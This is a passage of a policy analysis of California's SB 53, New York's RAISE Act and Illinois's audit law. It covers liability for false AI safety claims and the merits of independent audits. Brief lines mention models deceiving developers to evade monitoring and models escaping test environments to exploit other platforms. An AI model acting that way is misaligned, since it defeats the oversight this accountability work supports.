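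Both attorneys general can therefore check a safety claim if they decide to, but neither law requires them to do so or sets a schedule for checks.

### Breaking a framework without saying anything false

Both penalty clauses list failure to comply with the framework separately from false statements, and a company can easily do one without the other. If a framework promises a certain test before every release and the company skips it, the company has broken the law whether it says nothing about the test or openly admits skipping it. A company can also follow its framework and still make a false statement, for example by exaggerating how many experts took part in a test.

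The good-faith exception applies only to the ban on false statements. A company that departs from its framework for a sincere and sensible reason cannot use it, though a judge could set a low penalty, and the company can also change the framework. The lack of a defense gives lawyers a reason to write frameworks with fewer firm promises, but New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" somewhat discourages this.

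The duty to follow a published framework applies only to the framework the statute requires. Anthropic lists its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy it first published in September 2023, alongside a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy wouldn't violate that duty, but falsely claiming to have kept the promise could still violate the ban, because the claim is about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

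A third kind of violation is failing to publish a "compliant document". The state can fine a large developer that leaves a required summary out of its transparency report, and doesn't have to prove that anything in the report is untrue.

### Six invented cases

Imagine a large frontier developer releasing a new frontier model in California.

The company writes that outside biologists spent two weeks testing the model. No outside biologists tested it, and the executive who approved the sentence knew that. This is a knowingly false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, and almost certainly a violation. If the framework also promised outside testing, the company has probably committed a second violation.

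Suppose instead that the company did run its tests, but an employee copied the previous model's score into the new system card. The published score is well below the danger threshold and the real one is above it. The mistake was honest, but comparing the card with the test record would have taken minutes, and the error reversed the conclusion. The statement was therefore probably unreasonable, and the company is probably liable. It would have a better defense if it had a sensible checking procedure that failed for an unusual reason. If the real score were also below the threshold, the error might not be material.

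Claims based on weak tests are harder to judge. A company might give its model a short multiple-choice biology quiz, see a low score, and honestly conclude that the model gives no meaningful help with weapons, even though skilled testers would have found otherwise within a week. If the company described the quiz accurately, it probably hasn't broken the law, since readers could see how thin the evidence was. Saying that "extensive testing found no meaningful help" would be much riskier. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a securities case, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead if it leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect.

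The outcome would then depend on what testing was reasonable, and both sides would call expert witnesses. The company could point out that SB 53 doesn't require it to match industry best practice, but that provision concerns what companies disclose, not how well they test. No court has decided how poor a test must be before relying on it is unreasonable.

A vague promise is much safer for the company. "We take biological risks extremely seriously and apply appropriate safeguards" is hard to prove false, and courts in consumer and securities cases often dismiss such language as puffery. The company could still be liable if it had no safeguards at all or never intended to apply any. In New York, a framework made up of such sentences might also violate the publication requirement, which calls for practices to be described in detail. That argument is weaker under California's wording.

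Whether leaving out a bad result is misleading depends on what else the company says. If it ran three tests, failed one, and reported only the other two as evidence of safety, it has told a half-truth and is probably liable. If it says nothing about the risk that the failed test measured, it hasn't made a false statement. But a large developer must summarize the results of the assessments it carries out under its framework, so leaving one out would probably make its transparency report noncompliant. The company might reply that the failed test was research outside the framework. A smaller frontier developer doesn't have to summarize any risk results, so it could lawfully say nothing.

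If a bad test result arrives a month after release, the company doesn't have to update the report until it releases a new or substantially modified model. A bad result also doesn't normally count as a critical safety incident. One exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The company must report that to the state even if nobody was hurt.

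Finally, the company states truthfully that a filter screens every conversation for weapons requests, but a determined user can get past the filter in an hour. The company has probably complied with both laws, because its description is accurate and neither law requires the filter to work. It would probably be misleading, though, for the company to say that the filter "prevents" misuse while knowing how easily it fails, or to claim to have reviewed the filter's adequacy if nobody had.

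Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) identifies this weakness in SB 53. It argues that disclosure changes behavior only when backed by enforcement and performance standards, and scores the law 2 out of 5 for accountability. The score seems a bit harsh, since the paper credits SB 53 only with whistleblower protections and incident reports and omits the penalties for false statements. But those penalties wouldn't help in the case of the leaky filter.

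### Other laws that cover the same statements

SB 53 and the RAISE Act add to existing law without replacing it, so a single false safety claim could break several laws.

State consumer law is the most obvious of these. California bans fraudulent business practices and false advertising, and local prosecutors as well as the attorney general can bring cases. New York bans deceptive business practices, and the New York State Senate's *Section 350-D* (2023) sets a penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation. That is far less than $1 million, but a company can commit many violations in one advertising campaign. These laws also cover models below the computing threshold and companies below the revenue threshold. Consumers can also sue, although someone who bought a chatbot subscription may find it hard to show what a false claim about catastrophic risk cost them.

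Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive commercial practices nationwide. Only the commission can enforce it. For a first offense, the commission usually obtains an order to stop, and the company can be fined if it breaks that order. Companies often use disclaimers to protect themselves, but *Algorithmic UDAP* finds it unclear whether disclaimers are enough to protect firms that put chatbots into consumer services. Similarly, a warning that "no test can rule out every risk" might not protect a company from liability for claiming it had tested thoroughly.

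Consumer law applies most clearly to statements that help sell something. A system card might qualify, especially if the sales team sends it to customers. Testimony to a legislature probably doesn't, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover it.

Securities law became much more important in November 2026, when Anthropic listed its shares. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue under the Securities Act of 1933 if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained a material falsehood. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, or even that it was careless. The company can't plead good faith, though it could under SB 53. Congress also excluded initial public offerings from the law that protects many forward-looking statements from investors' lawsuits.

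Later statements come under a separate federal rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, which also applies to private share sales. A false claim in a system card or an interview could violate the rule if investors relied on it and lost money. Investors would have to show intent or serious recklessness, so a careless error that violates SB 53 might not be securities fraud. But investors in a widely traded company often don't have to prove that they read the statement, because courts presume that the market price reflected it.

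A lawsuit by thousands of investors could cost a company far more than any penalty under the AI laws, but it protects investors' money, not public safety. If the share price doesn't fall, there may be nothing to recover. Whether a fact is material also depends on what it means for the value of the shares. For events that may never happen, courts weigh the probability against the size of the effect, so investors can at least argue that even a small chance of catastrophe is material.

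The State of AI describes the choice this created for Anthropic before the listing. If the company described catastrophic risk as bluntly as its staff do, it would give opponents an official document conceding the danger. If it played the risk down, the staff's public remarks would contradict it.

### Whether the ban rewards saying less

A company can avoid most of these problems by saying less about catastrophic risk. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that any statement might turn out to be materially false or misleading, so the safest course in interviews and blog posts is to say nothing. The pressure to stay silent would be strongest when a company's honest view differs from what most people think, since others are more likely to call such a view misleading.

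Another user, tlevin, replied that this would be a serious problem if the ban were the law's only provision, but SB 53 also requires companies to publish their frameworks and risk summaries. If companies must say something reasonably detailed, tlevin argued, penalizing false statements made in bad faith does more good than harm. The ban also covers sincere statements that were unreasonable. The original commenter accepted that the law as a whole might be beneficial, but maintained that the incentive remains wherever companies can choose whether to speak.

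A large developer can't omit its risk summaries to avoid liability, because omitting them is itself a violation. But it can cancel an interview, or have a lawyer remove the most informative paragraph from a blog post. Companies already had reasons to avoid discussing risk, so it is hard to know how much the ban adds to their reluctance. The good-faith exception should reassure a researcher who gives an honest and well-founded estimate, although a cautious lawyer may not want to rely on it before it has been tested in court.

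The publication duties also set a rather low minimum for detail. A company can meet California's duty with fairly vague wording. New York's minimum will be higher if its courts strictly enforce the words "in detail." Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish anything about catastrophic risk, so the duties don't offset their incentive to keep quiet.

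## The case for disclosure backed by liability

Supporters of SB 53 and the RAISE Act argue that a company that must publish its safety plan, follow it and tell the truth about it already has good reasons to behave well, and that audits would add little until people know how to do them. They don't deny that the laws leave safety claims unchecked. John Bailey makes the case for disclosure in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, and says transparency holds developers to their safety commitments.

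### How disclosure is supposed to work

The case for disclosure starts from the voluntary safety policies that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had before SB 53. Any of these companies could have dropped an expensive test when a rival pulled ahead. In a letter supporting the bill, reprinted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic warned that without it laboratories "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". SB 53 makes the promises in a company's framework binding. A company can still lower its standards, but it must do so publicly, and its rivals face the same requirement. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes much of the law as codifying what the major companies already claim to do.

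However, a company that promises little has few commitments to keep. Supporters rely on publication to address this, because researchers, journalists and customers can compare frameworks and ask why one company tests for a danger that another ignores. The committee's staff noted that the older voluntary reports varied so much in detail that readers could wrongly conclude some models were safer than others. A common list of topics should help, though perhaps not much, since each company still decides what to write under each one.

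Publication also puts a company's knowledge on record. The expert report that Newsom commissioned drew this lesson from the tobacco industry, which concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. A developer that has to summarize the results of its risk assessments on release day will find it harder to claim years later that it didn't know about the risks.

The ban on false statements is meant to make companies' published safety claims worth reading. Without it, a careless company could post the same reassuring sentence as a careful one without risking a penalty. The ban makes that sentence risky for a company whose records contradict it. An auditor's signature serves a similar purpose, but every company has to pay for an audit, including the honest ones, while only companies that the state catches have to pay a penalty. This is probably the best economic argument for liability,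 and it depends heavily on the state catching companies that make false statements.

Finally, disclosure lets the rules change with the science. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act too early may lock in policies that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. If California had written a particular biology test into law in 2025, companies might now be running a test that is too easy for their models. Under SB 53, a company can replace an outdated test itself while the state collects evidence for deciding what to require later.

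But most of that evidence comes from the companies whose claims nobody checks. If a company hides a bad result and nobody notices, legislators see a clean record and may conclude that audits are unnecessary.

### What Ball and Kokotajlo proposed

Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had disagreed about SB 1047, set out an early version of this view two weeks after the veto, in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Ball was a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, ran the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI. They argued that because people outside the laboratories could see so little, the public might pass "clueless laws" or fail to act when it should, and a company might even build a system of world-changing power more or less in secret. They preferred transparency to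 other kinds of regulation because it could do less damage if it turned out to be a mistake and more people would support it.

They proposed four measures, which governments could require or companies could adopt voluntarily:

- A laboratory would tell the public when it first saw a major new capability in a model, as defined by its own safety plan. It wouldn't have to explain how it got there, and a federal institute could make the announcement without naming the company.
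- Companies would publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, so that users could tell intended behavior from malfunctions.
- Companies would publish their safety cases, which are reasoned arguments that a model will behave as intended or at least won't cause a catastrophe. They could redact sensitive parts, and no regulator would have to approve the argument.
- Employees who reported lawbreaking or extreme risks would have legal protection, starting from the text of SB 1047.

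SB 53 adopted only part of what Ball and Kokotajlo proposed in 2024. It protects some whistleblowers, but its risk summaries can be much less detailed than a safety case, and companies don't have to publish their models' training goals or announce dangerous capabilities in unreleased models. The case for relying on outside readers is therefore weaker for SB 53 than for the 2024 proposals, because readers get less information. However, California and New York both added a penalty for false statements, which Ball and Kokotajlo did not propose.

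Neither man's later work treats publication as sufficient. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball proposed that governments authorize private bodies to certify developers. Participation would be voluntary, and companies that took part would get some protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Ball therefore accepted outside verification, but wanted to reward companies for it instead of compelling them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, July 2025) argued that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. That approach suits a check on a company's conduct better than a test of a single model. Ball later advised on the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues, and now works at OpenAI.

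Kokotajlo has gone further. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to AI 2040, a later project he discussed on a Lawfare podcast, considers who should get enough real-time access to data centers "to be confident in what they are doing". The plan depends on a "trustless" agreement between the United States and China, in which neither has to take the other's word, so it requires far more than reading documents. This doesn't mean he wants annual audits in California, because two rival governments have much less reason to trust each other than a state has to trust a company it can sue. The AI Futures Project was listed as a supporter of SB 53 after legislators had removed the audits, although the committee warned that some groups might not have updated their positions.

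### Enough, or only a first step

Few people argue in public that disclosure and liability will always be enough. The two governors came closest when they signed the laws. Newsom (2025) wrote in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* that the law would give Californians greater confidence that companies were developing frontier models responsibly. He asked the Legislature only to keep the law aligned with any federal standards. Governor Hochul called the RAISE Act "a strong and sensible standard", according to CIO Dive.

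Hochul said she had insisted on narrowing the bill because it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She therefore had legislators add frameworks with "standardized criteria". Her objection is reasonable when applied to the earlier ban on unreasonably risky models, but the criteria that replaced the ban are little more than a list of topics.

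Most other supporters call the laws a beginning. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as "a critical first step". The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) quotes the three leaders of Newsom's expert group as saying that the law "moves us towards" their principle of trust but verify. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, quotes Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, as saying that the act laid a foundation for more legislation. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Andrews that such laws should be "the starting point, not the finish line".

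Anthropic's position is a little less clear. In its letter on SB 53, Anthropic presented disclosure as a form of verification, but in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, it called its own transparency proposal "a practical first step" that could help policymakers decide whether to regulate further.

Newsom now belongs in the second group too. In November 2026, less than fourteen months after he signed SB 53, his administration recommended that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on other companies' platforms. Two weeks later he was planning an order to help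 agencies implement new AI rules faster, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026).

The trade associations that oppose audits don't really belong in either group, because they would mostly have preferred less disclosure as well. The software industry's BSA (2025) opposed SB 53 outright, and the coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce wanted less disclosure than the law requires. Their objections to audits still support the case for disclosure first.

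### Objections to requiring audits now

NetChoice (2026), an internet industry association, gave the fullest version of these objections in testimony against Illinois's SB 315. The bill would have required large developers to hire independent auditors every year from January 2028, with penalties of up to $3 million for violations. The auditors would have had to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and NetChoice pointed out that none exist for frontier AI safety. Financial auditors have detailed rules on what counts as revenue and what evidence they need. Without comparable rules, two competent AI auditors could examine the same company and reach opposite conclusions, with no agreed standard for deciding which was right.

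NetChoice also asked how an auditor could judge whether a company had avoided "unreasonable" catastrophic risk. Is a 0.1 percent chance unreasonable, or 0.01 percent? Does "meaningful" human oversight mean that a person reviews every decision, or every tenth one? These questions are hard for any audit that covers adequacy, as SB 1047's would have. They matter much less for the audit clause deleted from SB 53, because an auditor can check whether a company kept a promise without deciding how much risk is acceptable.

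A shortage of auditors is a separate problem. No one licenses or certifies AI safety auditors, and NetChoice saw no established way to oversee them. In CTA (2025), the Consumer Technology Association objected to audits in SB 503, a California bill on AI in health care, partly because it considered the auditing industry too immature for companies to be sure of complying. One committee had added audit requirements to both SB 503 and SB 53 on the same day.

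This objection can become circular. In August 2025, BSA wrote to California's legislators about AB 1405, a bill to register AI auditors and set standards for their conduct. It warned against requiring audits because the field lacked comprehensive standards and a robust framework for auditors' professional conduct. A year later, BSA opposed SB 813, which creates a system for the state to designate verification organizations. It called the bill "premature", partly because California had no general requirement for private companies to have audits. If the state can't require audits until it has qualified auditors, and can't start qualifying auditors until it requires audits, it will never have either. BSA objected in particular to a framework for one state, so it might accept standards from a national or international body. NetChoice proposed a clearer solution, suggesting that Illinois commission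 an independent study and start the audits only once the standards and auditors existed.

Companies also worry that audits could expose their secrets. An auditor with full access could see unpublished research, security weaknesses and perhaps instructions for getting around a model's safeguards. The Chamber of Commerce coalition had a similar worry about SB 53's confidential summaries, and an auditor's files would probably contain far more. A company can reduce this risk by making auditors read sensitive records on its own premises and keep no copies. Audits also have an advantage over publication, because an auditor can examine dangerous details without anyone having to publish them.

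NetChoice argued that paying auditors would take money away from research, including safety research. It also predicted that startups would suffer most, which is hard to reconcile with an audit duty that applied only to large frontier developers. For those companies, staff time may matter more than fees, because the few people who can explain a complicated safety test to an auditor are often the ones who should be running the next test.

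The last objection is that a bad audit can be worse than none. NetChoice predicted that audits without standards would become "theater". A reader who distrusts a company's own claim might believe it once an auditor has signed off, even if the auditor checked only the paperwork. An audit could also weaken the false-statement ban, because a company accused of a false claim could cite its clean audit as evidence that the claim was reasonable under the circumstances, and a judge might well agree. This is a good reason not to require superficial audits, but it doesn't count against thorough ones, which would help honest companies and expose dishonest ones.

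### What the argument assumes

Liability keeps companies honest only if someone suspects a false claim and a prosecutor pursues it. The suspicion can come from an outside reader or an employee. These sources don't both have to work every time, but the argument fails if neither does.

Outside readers can't tell a false test score from a true one just by looking at it. Supporters can reply that readers only need to find a discrepancy and report it to the attorney general, who can demand the records. Readers can test the released model, compare this year's framework with last year's, or notice that a system card contradicts an executive's interview. Ball and Kokotajlo expected scientists to evaluate published safety cases and offer feedback. This should work fairly well for catching poor reasoning, but much less well for catching a false claim about a test that only the company saw. A short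 summary may also contain too little reasoning for experts to criticize.

Supporters therefore rely heavily on insiders. Ball and Kokotajlo called whistleblower protections "essential" for holding companies to their own commitments. SB 53 protects employees who report false statements in a framework or transparency report, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. But SB 53's protection may not cover an engineer or press officer whose job doesn't involve safety risks.

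California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. Before SB 53, a company that ignored its own safety policy often broke no law, so an employee who reported it might have had no protection. Now that companies have a legal duty to follow their frameworks and not to lie about them, the general law covers many of these reports. New York's general whistleblower law similarly protects workers who report violations, including many independent contractors, which partly makes up for the missing protections in the RAISE Act. Even with legal protection, an employee may stay silent for fear of harming their career in a small industry, or may not know that the published number is wrong.

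A prosecutor then has to take the case. Berman and Oberfield call New York's maximum penalties "modest", and an attorney general with a limited staff might prefer a fraud case with identifiable victims to a dispute over biology tests. Supporters can answer that an elected attorney general has plenty to gain from catching a famous company in a lie about public safety, and that a company's lawyers will check its claims more carefully even if the state rarely sues. Few lawsuits could therefore mean either that the law is deterring false claims or that nobody is checking for them.

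From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's attorney general to send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized information about the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed. If employees keep reporting false claims and the office brings no cases, legislators can ask why. The annual report won't cover false claims that no employee reported.

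## The case for annual audits by firms the developer hires

An annual audit takes place whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Supporters consider this the main thing missing from the California and New York laws, under which a false safety claim can stand for years if no employee reports it and no prosecutor asks for the records. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies California's ban on false statements and also requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent firm each year to audit its compliance. The House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk SLG. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and the audits start on 1 January 2028.

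### Why the backers want a yearly check

Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI Project complained that AI companies "grade their own homework", as quoted by AnIntent. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois bill, wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", she said in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

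In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders should verify developers' safety claims, and judge their systems and practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". They argue that publication isn't enough for this because companies have good reasons to keep many of the important details secret.

They also point to a conflict of interest inside the companies, where safety teams can come under pressure to test less or approve a model early so it launches on time. And they worry that a careless company can make the same claims as a careful one for less money. The false-statement ban solves this problem only when the state catches the careless company. Voluntary audits wouldn't solve it, since the companies with the most to hide could decline them and save the money.

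There is little evidence yet on how well AI compliance audits work. Brundage and colleagues note that British and American government testers found flaws that developers fixed before release, but those testers were evaluating models rather than auditing compliance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, came closer to an audit when it read the unredacted version of a company's safety document and could then tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Several of the Brundage paper's authors have some stake in the idea because they work for organizations that might win audit contracts, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. Dean Ball, who wanted certification to be voluntary, is also a co-author, though according to the paper, not every author endorses every claim.

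### Who hires the auditor, and who pays

Under the Illinois Act, the developer chooses the auditor, negotiates the fee and pays it. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the results. The auditor's report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it.

These rules stop a developer from paying a bonus for a clean report, but they don't stop it from hiring a friendlier firm the next year. An auditor who knows this may go easy on a client even if the two never agree to it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as warnings about auditors that depend on a few large clients. Financial regulators often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of the firm's annual fees. Few companies build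 frontier models, so a specialist AI auditor might have only three clients, at least one of which would supply a third or more of its fees.

The paper recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, limits on selling consulting services to audit clients, and standard contracts. Illinois requires none of these, but it does require the lead auditor to sign the report, a rule that the paper credits with improving results in financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues would also like insurers, a fund run by regulators or an industry levy to pay for audits, but they don't recommend a particular model because few studies have tested the alternatives. The objection is serious against the Illinois rules as written but weaker against audits in general, because legislators could keep the audit and change who pays.

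### Who is qualified

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. The Act contains no penalty for auditors, though the clause California deleted had one.

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside evaluations of frontier AI safety. METR has 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research has 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, but it is a government body, not a firm that developers can hire.

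However, a compliance audit needs fewer of these specialists than a model evaluation does. Much of the work is reading records and testing internal controls, which accountants, lawyers and security testers already do in other industries. Only a handful of companies will need an audit. Brundage and colleagues think the existing talent could probably cover the less demanding kinds of audit for the whole industry.

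The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) adds that the 2028 start gives everyone time to prepare and that the law will encourage firms to train auditors. The second point is a prediction, but if it is right, the state can require audits before there are enough auditors, rather than waiting for firms to train them without a requirement. The center also suggests that Illinois's emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate, which would partly answer NetChoice's complaint about missing standards.

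### What the auditor sees and what the state receives

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions address much of the industry's worry about leaks, though an auditor who can't take notes will find it harder to defend a finding later.

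The Act mentions materials but not staff interviews or access to the models, so a developer could argue that it doesn't have to provide either. The auditor must describe the methods used and the information reviewed, so a reader of the report might at least notice if the auditor didn't interview the safety team. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw negative conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

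The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties and explain any material deviations. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the emergency management agency.

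If the Illinois attorney general asks to see more, the developer must grant access to the report "with redactions", whereas SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general see the full report. The Illinois attorney general would apparently need another power, such as a subpoena, to read the redacted parts. But the Illinois Act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records law, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some.

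A developer that skips its audit faces a maximum penalty of $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit lasting several months could cost $1 million or more. A developer could therefore skip its first audit and pay no more in penalties than it saved in fees, although it would also have to explain itself in court and in the press. The same maximum penalties apply to making false statements and to violating the framework. The attorney general has to bring the case, and an audit report that describes a material deviation would make it much easier to prove.

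### One commitment, checked step by step

In the earlier example, an invented company's model scored just below its biological-weapons threshold, within the margin of error. The company's framework might also commit it to test the final version of the model with its refusals switched off before each release, and to have a safety committee approve the results in writing.

The auditor first needs a complete list of the year's releases, including substantial modifications of older models. The safety team's list isn't enough, because a model the team never tested could also be missing from it. Deployment logs and records of computing use provide a separate count. If nine releases appear in the logs but the safety team has test files for only seven, the auditor can report that the company has no evidence of testing for the other two. If a product manager says both were minor updates, the auditor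 would compare that explanation with the framework, which has to describe how the company decides when a modification is substantial.

The auditor next checks the test logs, which should show the date, the exact version of the model and whether its refusals were turned off. If the version number matches the one in the release record, the auditor can report that the company tested the model it released. If the company tested a version from three weeks earlier, it broke the commitment, and the auditor must decide whether the difference was material.

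The auditor would then ask the engineer who ran the test to show where the published score came from, and rerun a sample of the questions. A similar result would support the company's account of how it ran the test. If the auditor finds in the raw files that the engineer ran the test five times and reported only the lowest score, that selective reporting could violate the false-statement ban even if the framework never mentioned repeat runs.

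The committee's approval should carry a date. If that date is later than the release date, the company broke its commitment. The minutes may not show any problems, so the auditor should also speak separately to the committee's chair and to the two biologists who thought the model belonged above the threshold. The biologists might reveal that the committee never saw the margin of error. This wouldn't break the framework, which promised only that the committee would give its approval, but it would support a criticism of the company's internal controls.

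Finally, the auditor compares the records with the published sentence, "We tested this model for biological-weapons assistance and found it below our threshold." The sentence is literally true, but the auditor might still report that it could mislead readers, because the company left out how close the result was to the threshold and that two of its own experts disagreed.

In most of these steps, the auditor compares two sources within the company, such as a log and a memo, and so can catch an error that no individual employee has noticed.

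### Compliance, adequacy and vague promises

Our hypothetical auditor could conclude that the company did everything it promised without asking whether its threshold was too high or its test too easy. The Act requires an opinion on compliance, and the auditor's recommendations only have to cover how the company could comply better. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits as "examining model risks and mitigations", which suggests more than the Act requires. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights more accurately calls the audit "relatively modest" and defends this choice, arguing that experts still disagree about how to measure safety.

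But the audit goes beyond the framework to every duty in the same section of the Act, including the ban on false statements. An auditor who takes this seriously has to consider whether the company's public claims were true and, if they weren't, whether the company had reasonable grounds for making them. If the company claimed "extensive testing" on the basis of a short quiz, the auditor can't decide whether the claim was misleading without assessing the quiz. A compliance audit can therefore involve some judgments about adequacy, although a cautious auditor could avoid most of them by checking only simple factual claims.

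Vague frameworks are a bigger problem, because Illinois lets a developer make its audit easier by promising less. The NYU center quotes a laboratory's statement that "we may also solicit external expert input" as a commitment that nobody can meaningfully audit. The deleted California clause would have made auditors list any parts of a company's protocol that were too unclear to assess. Illinois left this out. It also followed California in asking companies to describe how they "approach" each topic, instead of adopting New York's stricter demand for detail.

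Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge companies against industry best practice and outside standards as well as the companies' own policies. They concede that existing regulations contain few substantive standards. Until legislators or standards bodies write some, an auditor who called a framework inadequate would mostly be giving a professional opinion.

### How much confidence an audit can give

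Audits of the same company can differ greatly in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference visible. Higher levels require more access and rely less on the company's own statements. The table gives their rough estimates of how long an audit at each level takes and how much it costs.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor could find | What the auditor could miss |
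|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Differences between the documents and what staff did; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Careless practices; selective reporting of test results; broken rules in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
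| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

"Frontier AI Auditing" (January 2026) recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of writing.

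The Illinois Act doesn't specify an assurance level. The audit of the biological-weapons commitment would be roughly AAL-2, because the auditor reran tests, sampled logs and interviewed staff from several teams. At AAL-1, the auditor would mostly have accepted the company's account. A developer could argue that a cheap AAL-1 audit satisfies the Act, but such an audit would leave much of the verification gap open. The requirement to assess internal controls "in detail" is probably the best argument that the Act requires a more thorough one.

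Even an AAL-2 audit is better at finding mistakes than lies. A company that hides a training run or keeps a second set of test results could deceive the auditor, and an employee who knows about it would be more likely than the auditor to expose it. Audits are therefore most useful against careless false statements that everyone at the company believes, such as a score copied from the wrong model, because no whistleblower will report an error that nobody has noticed.

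An audit can also assess some of a company's systems accurately but give a misleading picture of the company as a whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error". An auditor might spend months on the flagship chatbot while a more dangerous model runs inside the company with fewer safeguards. Or the public product might be well protected while thieves can reach the model weights through a poorly secured research server. The Illinois audit should reduce this risk, because frameworks must cover internal use and the security of unreleased weights. But the framework describes only how the company approaches these matters, so the auditor would still have to look for systems that the safety team didn't mention.

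### Yearly audits of models that change every few weeks

Large developers can release a new model every few weeks, and they change existing products by adding tools, loosening filters or rewriting instructions. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. For example, a finding that a model can't help with cyberattacks may no longer hold after the company connects the model to new software.

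This is a strong objection to yearly model evaluations. It matters less for compliance, because an auditor can still discover in December that a safety committee approved a release a week late in March. Governance also changes more slowly than models, and Brundage and colleagues recommend auditing it once or twice a year. They also recommend reviews after major releases and incidents, and automated monitoring of the models' behavior. Illinois requires only the yearly audit.

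The delay still limits what the audit can achieve. Suppose a company releases a model in January 2028 without the promised test. If the auditor reviews the whole year and delivers the report at the end of March 2029, the public might not see it until the end of April. By then, the company may have replaced the model several times. The Act doesn't set a deadline for finishing the audit or specify what period it must cover. The duty to publish a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who started that day would have almost no record of compliance with the Illinois framework to examine.

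An audit of this kind can't stop a dangerous release, but it can make one less likely, because anyone who decides to skip a test will know that the auditor will ask for the records. Nothing in the Act prevents a company that wants faster results from having its auditor check each release as it happens and write a single report at the end of the year.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill

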